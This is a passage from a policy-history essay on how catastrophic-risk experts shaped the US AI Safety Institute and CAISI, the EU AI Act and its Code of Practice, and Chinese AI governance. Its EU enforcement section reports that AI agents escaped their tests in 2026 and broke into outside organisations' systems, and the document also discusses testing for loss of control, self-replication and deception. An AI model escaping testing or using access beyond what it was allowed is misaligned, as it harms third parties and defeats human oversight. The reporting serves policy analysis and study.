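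The objection to Christiano still had some force. NIST's authority rests on careful measurement, and nobody had measured the odds of catastrophe. Staff had reason to fear for the agency's reputation if they thought political appointees had skipped the normal hiring process to hire a man with such views. But the institute needed somebody who knew how to test frontier models, and Christiano had founded the organisation behind ARC Evals, which ran some of the first tests for self-replication. His forecast was a personal opinion that the institute never adopted.

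In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. That November, working with Britain's AISI, it published its first results, on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards held up.

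Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, which the order had requested, made this work a more established part of government. Much of the memorandum concerned using AI in defence and intelligence faster than China did. It also made the institute the companies' main point of contact for testing, and required it to try, within six months, to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and whether a model could act maliciously on its own or automate the development of other models. A catastrophic-risk expert could have written this list. The Energy Department was given responsibility for nuclear risks.

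### Revocation, and what an order can't protect

Trump took office twelve weeks later, on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that he rescinded Executive Order 14110 that day, through an order that cancelled many of Biden's. His party had promised this in its platform the previous July, so he can't have been responding to anything the institute did.

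In an April 2024 paper quoted in Cruz's letter, RAND researchers warned that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and urged Congress to consider permanent legislation. Biden had used an order because Congress hadn't passed a law and an order could be issued quickly. But a new president could revoke it in 2025 with only his signature, whereas repealing a statute would require majorities in both houses and, in practice, usually 60 of the 100 senators.

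In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made companies report on large models every three months, but it didn't finish the rule before Biden left office. A finished rule would have been somewhat harder to undo than an executive order, because repealing it would have required the department to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court could review. Bills to establish the institute in law also failed in 2024, although they had supporters in both parties and in the industry.

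Some measures outlasted the order because they had a different legal basis. According to the consumer group Public Knowledge (2025), Congress had allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million a year on the institute, so the institute did not depend on the order. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in place. The Defense Production Act also remained law, and another president could use it to demand the same reports. Instead of cancelling the AI memorandum immediately, Trump ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda.

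Kelly left in February 2025. According to the technology publication Pirate Wires, most of Biden's senior AI officials went to universities and think tanks, and a few went to AI companies. NIST staff expected heavy cuts, and some of the strongest objections came from the industry whose models the institute tested. Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025) reports that technology groups wrote to Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, warning that cuts could weaken America's lead in AI. They reminded him that Trump had started NIST's work on AI in his first term. Companies had good reasons to want a small federal office that wrote voluntary standards and could not punish them.

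### The old mandate and the new one

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, but the mandate he gave the centre was mostly about national security. The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July, gave the centre more tasks. The table compares what Biden's order, memorandum and institute had set out with what is in Lutnick's statement and the plan.

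| Task | Under Biden, 2023–24 | Under Trump, June–July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with AI companies | The institute is their main contact for testing | CAISI is their main contact for testing | Kept |
| Testing models before release | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Kept |
| Weapons and hacking | Tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks | Tests for the same three, as "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
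| Loss of control | Tests for malicious autonomous behaviour and automated AI development | Not among the named risks; the plan proposes research on controlling and understanding models | Weakened |
| Reports on large training runs | Compulsory | None | Dropped |
| DNA screening | Federally funded buyers use companies that attest to screening | The same buyers, with enforcement in place of attestation | Strengthened on paper |
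| Bias and misinformation | Part of NIST's guidance on AI risk | The plan tells NIST to remove misinformation and diversity from it | Dropped |
| Chinese models | A minor subject | Tests for backdoors, censorship and foreign influence | Added |
| Work with other countries | Leads a network of safety institutes | Resists "burdensome" foreign regulation of American companies | Reversed |

The catastrophic-risk experts lost the only binding requirement on companies but kept most of their tests. Most surprisingly, Trump's plan came closer to Alstott's fifth and sixth proposals, on DNA screening, than Biden's order had, because it called for enforcement and for synthesis companies to share information about suspicious customers. Trump had ordered a revised screening framework in May 2025, but the science office missed its August deadline.

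The change of mandate mattered most for loss of control. Requiring risks to be "demonstrable" is sensible for a measurement agency, but it disadvantages the worry that most distinguishes the catastrophic-risk experts, which concerns abilities that models may not yet have. America's AI Action Plan did not dismiss that worry, though. It said that developers poorly understood how frontier models work, and proposed a research programme on controlling them, with CAISI taking part.

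The tests also continued in practice. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user, and that an attacker could have combined them to take over the user's session. OpenAI fixed its product because of a government test, a result that was hard to find under the first mandate, but it had chosen to take part. In November 2025, CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, judged that existing voluntary information sharing was insufficient and that expertise remained concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tried to catch up (CNAS 2025).

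### CAISI in 2026

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration moved back towards some of the policies it had cancelled (Fortune, 2026). In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which encourages companies to give the government access to frontier models 30 days before release and orders agencies to strengthen their networks against attack. The Congressional Research Service found that some of the tasks it assigns resemble those in Biden's order.

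Biden's order required companies to send reports but not to hand over their models. Under Trump's order, the government asks for the model itself, which is far more useful to a tester, but companies can refuse. Defense One (2026) reports that an earlier outline had called for 90 days, and that the White House had dropped a previous version two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation. The final order also forbids agencies to impose licences or to require approval before release. The government had again accepted the experts' view of which models needed testing, but had again left out measures the companies objected to.

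CAISI was poorly prepared for the extra work. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

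The centre also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it still had no permanent director. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

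Some observers thought this might help the centre, since an office close to the president can get attention and money, and Trump had by then created a Super Intelligence Force. Critics feared that officials would soften or bury findings that embarrassed the industry. The critics' concern is the more serious one while the centre publishes nothing, because outsiders can't compare what its testers found with what the White House decided. Three years after Biden's order, the agency still used the experts' methods but no longer decided who would see the results.

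## Frontier risk in binding law: the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union put duties for frontier AI into a statute, which neither Britain nor the United States had done. The law can be amended only if the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a change and both the European Parliament and the Council, where member governments vote, agree to it. If legal power makes influence last, the catastrophic-risk experts should have kept more influence in Brussels than in London or Washington. Their share of responsibility for the law is harder to establish.

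### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, because it regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model had no single use, so its developer could sell it to a recruitment firm and leave the firm to comply.

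The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, objected to this gap in August 2021 in its reply to the Commission's consultation. Slovenia, which chaired the Council's negotiations that autumn, wrote the first draft that mentioned general-purpose systems, but largely exempted them. France took over the chair in 2022 and brought them back in. On 6 December 2022 the member governments agreed to apply some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, with the details to follow.

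ChatGPT had then been out for six days, and the governments had been negotiating their text for months. The EU therefore started to regulate general-purpose AI before the shock of ChatGPT, which supposedly made governments listen. In September 2022, OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper, later obtained by TIME, in which it argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system.

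ChatGPT made members of the European Parliament more ambitious. The position they adopted on 14 June 2023 required developers of any foundation model to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The duties were the same for a small model as for GPT-4, and the list of risks did not include loss of control.

Critics of the catastrophic-risk experts influenced this text at least as much as the experts did. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute and more than 50 researchers, including Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, had urged the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI. They argued that developers make choices about data and design that later users can't correct. The two groups disagreed about the risk of extinction, but both wanted general-purpose AI covered, and the Parliament would probably have covered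 it even if only one of them had asked.

### The November paper and Mistral

In autumn 2023 the negotiators moved towards a graduated system, with stricter duties for more powerful models. This suited both the catastrophic-risk experts, who cared most about frontier models, and smaller companies, which would escape most of the burden. Then three of the largest member states objected to any binding rules for the models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed their objection to pressure from their own AI companies.

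In a joint paper that leaked in November, France, Germany and Italy opposed what they called untested norms and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the time being, according to Table.Media's *Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models* (2023). They wanted the law to cover AI systems and their uses, not the underlying models. Companies would instead have had to publish technical data sheets with information about each model, its intended uses and the results of studies on bias, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that the code would have bound large and small providers that signed it, with no sanctions at first.

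The French company with the most to lose was Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring by former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the EU should regulate products built on models, not the models themselves. One of its advisers and shareholders was Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022 and was still very well connected in the government. Germany's equivalent was Aleph Alpha. It was enough for the two companies to argue that Europe finally had companies that might compete with OpenAI and that the law could ruin them; they did not have to persuade ministers that AI was harmless.

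Industry also had far more access than researchers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society, and one with academics. The count leaves out emails, phone calls and meetings with junior staff, and doesn't measure what anyone achieved. But access did not determine influence, since the EU still regulated the models.

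The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but, in Taylor Wessing's assessment, weakened the rules overall. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that people would regard an AI Act without foundation models as a historic failure. On 8 December, after a session spread over three days, the negotiators agreed on a text that still covered foundation models. President Macron complained within days that Europe was regulating things it would no longer produce or invent, but all 27 governments approved the text in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed politicians who had defended it as Europe's independent alternative to the American companies.

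The experts' letter probably did not decide the matter. The Parliament had already voted for binding duties and could refuse to pass a law without them. The governments did not want to lose the rest of the Act after two and a half years of work. France, Germany and Italy had to accept binding duties but did better on the details, since the agreed law let companies rely on a code of practice to show compliance and delayed fines for general-purpose models until August 2026.

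### Two tiers and a threshold

Developers of general-purpose models in the lower tier have mainly to provide information. They document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk form the upper tier, and *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), in which the Commission's new AI Office invited people to help write the code, sums up the extra duties in Article 55 of the Act:

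- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- assess possible systemic risks and reduce them;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack;
- track and report serious incidents, along with possible corrections.

The law presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25). Such thresholds have a history in safety research, and this one is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced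 models, which only a handful of companies were then developing.

Because this is a presumption, a company can argue that its model lacks the dangerous abilities the threshold is meant to indicate. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. This makes the rule harder to evade than a threshold alone, which a company could avoid by training a smaller model more cleverly.

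The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to *Article 51* in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act. Few people paid much attention to this exception in 2023, but it became important three years later, when models escaped from their tests.

### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The AI Office left that detail to a Code of Practice. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, and those that refuse must show it some other way.

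The AI Office appointed the people who led the drafting, and independent experts could apply. The selection criteria, reproduced in Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, were expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance. Three influential members of the European Parliament questioned the timing of the appointments and how much international expertise the group would have, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

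Nine people in three working groups drafted the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Matthias Samwald, an Austrian professor who works on evaluating models, chaired the group on risk assessment. Bengio chaired the one on technical measures to reduce risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on companies' internal governance.

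Several of the vice-chairs had already worked in or around British AI policy. Nitarshan Rajkumar, once the only frontier AI researcher in Britain's technology department, worked under Bengio. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the safety research group FAR.AI, describes him as a co-founder of AISI and describes another vice-chair, Alexander Zacherl, as an early staff member there. Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, was the lead author of the 2023 paper that discussed licences for frontier models. No other law in this period gave experts on catastrophic risk as large a share of the drafting.

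More than 1,000 stakeholders also contributed to the code, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Most could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks, but the Commission also invited the model developers to separate workshops with the chairs in each round. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a similar German group, complained in April 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access. The Commission could answer that the code would be useless if no company signed it, but the need for signatures gave companies a reason to hold out for a weaker text.

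### What changed between drafts

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 before the final version of 10 July 2025. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that they had focused on clarifying and simplifying the text. They had also changed the list of risks, and the changes show who was prevailing.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
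|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber-attacks | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale manipulation | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Optional | Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights, but need not treat discrimination as systemic |

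Rights groups protested against the third draft of the code, and Reporters Without Borders left the process. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, that the code was narrowing the law they had passed. They had a good case, because the Act includes harm to fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, and unelected experts were making part of that definition optional. The final text partly addressed their objections.

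The preamble to the Act, which legislators finished before the AI Office appointed any chair, already mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves. Loss of control therefore did not reach the code's compulsory list only because it worried Bengio and his colleagues. The drafters did keep it in the code when companies could have pressed for its removal, and they turned it from a phrase into a set of tasks. Discrimination, their critics' worry, may have become optional because it fits awkwardly with a threshold for the most powerful models, since a small model can reject job applicants as unfairly as a large one.

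The final chapter requires a company to write down in advance what levels of risk it will accept. Before releasing a model, the company must identify the risks, test for them, compare the results with those levels, add safeguards where needed and send the AI Office a report. It normally also needs outside evaluators. The company must make a first report within five days of learning that someone has stolen the model's weights or that the model has copied them out by itself. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that Jason Matheny founded, called the chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

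But the company sets its own levels of acceptable risk, subject to the AI Office's objections. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) still predicted that the code would push companies towards measurably safer practices. That seems right for a company with no safety policy, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies of roughly this kind. For them, the main change was that a regulator could now check whether they followed their policies.

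### Who signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. So did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, less than two years after the fight over the joint paper. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia entry. Musk had signed the pause letter, so he evidently objected to the rules on copyright and transparency.

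Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The big Chinese developers did not sign either. All these companies must still obey the Act if they sell models in the EU, so refusing mainly means that they will get more questions from the AI Office.

Mistral had not quite given up its earlier position. In early July 2025 Mensch joined more than 40 other European executives in asking the Commission to postpone parts of the Act for two years, including the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and those duties began to apply on 2 August, although political support had by then clearly moved away from the experts. Trump was attacking European technology rules, and the Commission had itself made deregulation a priority.

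### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the AI Office could not punish anyone. It held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as its tool of first choice even after 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the rules. If talking fails, it can escalate:

1. It sends a request for information.
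2. It evaluates the model itself.
3. It orders the company to reduce a risk.
4. It restricts the model in the EU, or has it withdrawn.

It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first requests for information went out in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler draws on experience representing developers and writes that the AI Office had been very cooperative and now expected them to be ready.

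By then OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had got into the systems of three other organisations. The AI Office judged that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which was relaying Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

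Lawyers disputed whether the Act applied, because the models had escaped during testing and the law exempts research before a model goes on the market. A Commission official answered that the office would not apply the rules during a test, but that they would apply once a model left the test and affected the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the official, calls this a broad reading that could lead to the first court cases. The Commission can point out that some of the Act's duties already apply before release, since companies must notify it while they are still developing a model in the upper tier. The companies can reply that a duty to announce a model is much narrower than a duty to prevent accidents with it. A court could reasonably side with either, but exempting a model that attacks outsiders would defeat much of the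 point of putting loss of control on the list.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, Virkkunen told Diário de Notícias (*Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*) and other Portuguese newspapers. She acknowledged that the companies had sent incident reports, but said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She also thought that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Euronews had called the October inquiry an investigation, but she described requests for information as the usual first step, which formal investigations could follow.

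Catastrophic-risk experts had an official role in this. The Act created a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on which models belong in the upper tier. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Bengio, Samwald and Anderljung among its members, along with Marius Hobbhahn and Hjalmar Wijk, who test models for deception and autonomy. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped to build Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI that improves itself. Officials in 2021 had seen these subjects as among the most speculative.

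The same network was also lobbying from outside. Nicolas Moës, the panel's vice-chair, has led The Future Society, a think tank. In November The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to use the whole range of penalties, including removing models from the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, summarises their complaint that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify such claims, including how much computation a company had used. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and declare their interests, but companies will probably object if they think the same people are campaigning for penalties and advising on whether to impose them.

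### What the simplification law spared

In 2026 the EU passed the AI Omnibus, a law to simplify its AI rules. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Enforcement of the general-purpose rules stayed on schedule. Article 51 and its two routes to the upper tier remain in the amended text of 27 July, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

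The people whom the original Act set out to protect lost the most. Job applicants rejected by automated systems will wait until at least the end of 2027 for the main safeguards, while the rules on loss of control, which the Commission had not thought of proposing in 2021, are in force. Similarly, in Britain, the renamed AISI kept its work on dangerous models and dropped its work on bias. In both places, politicians who wanted to reduce the burden on business found it easier to cut or delay what rights advocates had asked for.

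That may have had little to do with the authority of the experts' advice. Postponing the high-risk rules relieved thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, while the upper tier covers only a few companies, most of them American. The general-purpose duties had also been in force since August 2025, so suspending them would have removed an existing protection. That would have been hard to defend in a summer when AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems.

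Still, the EU is the clearest exception to the pattern of influence rising and then falling. The duties survived opposition from three large governments, a campaign by European executives, American pressure and a law designed to lighten the rules. The catastrophic-risk experts also had more formal access in 2026 than in 2023. They probably had little influence on whether the EU regulated general-purpose models, because the Parliament, rights groups and even the member governments had wanted some rules. They had much more influence on what the companies have to test for, as the theory predicts for experts who work at the technical stage.

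The EU's rules for general-purpose AI remained in force, but by early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fines under them and had not restricted any model. About 40 of the 140 staff in its AI Office worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office was still trying to find out how many incidents there had been.

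## Chinese scientists' access to policymakers on frontier AI risk

Chinese scientists who advise the government may look more successful than they were, because outsiders mostly see advice that the leaders accepted or didn't mind hearing in public. The Chinese Communist Party doesn't publish drafts of its main decisions. Its scientific advisers seldom reveal what they recommended, and those whose proposals fail have good reason to keep quiet. Experts' failures are easier to trace elsewhere. Anyone could compare the drafts of the EU's Code of Practice to see who was prevailing, and some failures in Britain and the United States are on record because unhappy experts complained to journalists.

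Public warnings are also hard to interpret. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, note that Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, so research priorities tend to follow national ones. A professor who warns of extinction may be trying to persuade the leaders, but the warning also shows that they tolerate the subject. Outsiders therefore have to infer access from who holds advisory posts, whom the leaders invite to lecture, and whose terms appear in official texts.

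### The scientists and their channels

Academics have a stronger voice in Chinese AI policy than in American. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, explains that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate, while academics sit on government advisory bodies and officials consult them. Four have been prominent on catastrophic risk:

- **Andrew Yao**, a computer scientist, won the Turing Award for his work at American universities and returned to China in 2004 to teach at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xi Jinping, China's leader, sent him a public letter of praise in 2024. That July, Yao told a conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".
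- **Xue Lan**, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance.
- **Zeng Yi**, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee on AI governance and directs an AI safety institute for the city of Beijing. He signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his warning to the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.
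- **Zhang Ya-Qin**, a former president of the search company Baidu, was a senior adviser to Bengio's international report. That is a channel to many governments, but a less direct one to his own than the posts Xue and Zeng held.

Xue had the best route into policy of the four, though Yao is the most famous. In September 2021 Xue's committee published ethical norms for AI that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms were guidance from one ministry and did not bind companies. They were published 14 months before ChatGPT was released, so some experts in China, as in Washington, had access to policymakers before ChatGPT made the subject much more prominent. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research centre, held a full day of talks on frontier AI safety between leading Chinese and Western scientists.

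Chinese scientists' highest channel to policymakers is the Politburo study session. About every six weeks, according to CSET, the party's top leaders hear an outside expert lecture on one policy issue, followed by a speech from Xi. The general secretary decides which subjects are important enough for a session, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The first session on AI was in October 2018, and the second was not until April 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. That delay fits poorly with the idea that a shock sends leaders looking for advice, although they may have sought it less publicly.

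Gao Wen, who directed a major AI laboratory, gave the 2018 lecture to the Politburo. In 2021 he and his co-authors wrote that if an AI system began to improve itself, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. He published this argument three years after the lecture, so it does not show that the Politburo had heard it.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

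Yao was also one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. The first three statements became steadily more specific:

1. In October 2023, Yao and three other prominent Chinese computer scientists joined Western colleagues in Oxford. They called coordinated action "critical to prevent uncontrolled frontier AI development from posing unacceptable risks to humanity".
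2. In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and proposed red lines that AI development should not cross. The signatories included Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu.
3. In September 2024, Yao, Xue and others asked governments to set up institutions for "emergency preparedness".

China's government was moving in a similar direction. In October 2023 Xi presented a Global AI Governance Initiative, which included a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xue's committee had used nearly the same words two years earlier, so the phrase can't have originated at the Oxford meeting. A few weeks after Xi presented the initiative, China accepted Sunak's invitation to Bletchley and sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and former AI researcher.

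China signed the Bletchley Declaration, but Sheehan notes that its officials had another reason to do so, having long worried that other countries would shut them out of international rule-making. For the scientists, the summit's main benefit was probably the example of the new British and American AI safety institutes. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about China having its own institute.

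### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a phrase that English speakers read as a promise to keep AI under human control may be about hacking, censorship or the survival of the regime. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against the growing Western belief that China and the West now mean the same thing by AI safety. The table quotes the wording in each official text that comes closest to the catastrophic-risk experts' concerns.

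| Date | Text | Closest wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | How, and at whose expense |
| July 2024 | Decision of the party's Third Plenum | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | Which risks *anquan* covers |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Covers weapons misuse and loss of human control | Whether anyone must act on it |
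| February 2025 | National Emergency Response Plan | "artificial intelligence security" incidents | What counts as one |
| April 2025 | Readout of the Politburo session | "safety, reliability and controllability" | Who controls what |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | "prevent loss of control" | Whether anyone must act on it |

The plenum is a meeting of the party's Central Committee that sets economic and social policy for years ahead. Its clause on AI is only twelve characters long in Chinese. Bit Wise gives the official translation in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. That translation uses "security" for *anquan* in the first half of the sentence, on computer networks, and "safety" in the second. Sheehan's more literal version is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". "Regulation" is a stronger word than the official "oversight", but neither version identifies a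 risk.

Sheehan therefore looks at where the clause appears. It is in a subsection on public security that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, while the plenum dealt with content made by generative AI elsewhere. He concludes that the party had large-scale threats to the public in mind, not censorship. That seems right, but an official study guide gives a different impression of which threats it meant. *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, published in translation by the American think tank CSIS, lists effects on jobs, law and social ethics, privacy and the norms of international relations. It mentions "unpredictable" risks from a disruptive technology, but not loss of control. The translator also switches between "safety" and "security", and calls Sunak's AI Safety Summit the "AI Security Summit".

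A provincial official came closer to the scientists' concerns. In the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, he called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable.

"Controllable" (*kekong*) is also ambiguous, since it can refer to technical control of AI systems or national control over the technology. At the April 2025 study session, Xi said AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, and called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". But he also called for "independent and controllable" chips and software, meaning that foreigners could not cut off China's supply. Party leaders had used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" for years, and Sheehan thinks they usually meant national control. The addition of early warning and emergency response makes the technical meaning more plausible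 in 2025, but doesn't establish it.

Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture at that session. He is not one of the four scientists best known for warning about AI catastrophe. Xinhua (2025), the state news agency, reported that he "put forward suggestions" but did not describe them.

### The two versions of the framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is much clearer about the risks. TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, published it with the national computer emergency centre. Both answer to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the first version already covered weapons and loss of control, although one of its principles was to "prioritize the innovative development of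 AI".

The 2025 revision went further. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that its drafters wanted humans to "retain the final decision-making authority" and suggested circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. The drafters also warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", and proposed leaving sensitive data on such weapons out of training to prevent it. Here "loss of control" means that dangerous knowledge spreads to terrorists, so counting the phrase would mix up misuse and runaway AI.

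The drafters came from government-linked technical bodies, laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the revision had brought existential risks into policy considerations. The framework is voluntary, but TC260 can turn such guidance into standards quickly. It published a draft plan for AI safety standards four months after the first version of the framework, and ten days after the second it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

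The standards that followed mostly addressed other problems. One from April 2025 covers 31 risks from generative AI, which Zhang and colleagues group under content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. They judge that Chinese regulation primarily targets harms from content and security problems rather than catastrophes. The guidance included the scientists' concerns, but these had barely affected what companies had to test.

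### The association presented in Paris

In February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris summit, Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to AISI. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai had spent months competing for the role. The association was a network that included Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry, so the government didn't have to choose among them.

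Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now heads a centre at Tsinghua, said the government had supported the association's creation, but Singer and colleagues could not determine which department was behind it. They found no separate staff or budget, and its website was only in English. Some members had tested models for dangerous abilities, but the association did no such testing itself. It was therefore more like a delegation than like AISI.

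The launch document has the most explicit wording of these texts, though it came from the association, not the government. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. The Chinese version mentions the same risks but proposes only early warning, with no mention of thresholds. A threshold is a commitment to a measurable limit, so foreign readers got a firmer proposal than Chinese readers did.

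Singer and colleagues see a similar difference in the name, because "development" comes before "safety" in Chinese. I would put less weight on this, because the Tsinghua institute that helped organise the event also put "development" first in its English report, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (Institute for AI International Governance, 2025).

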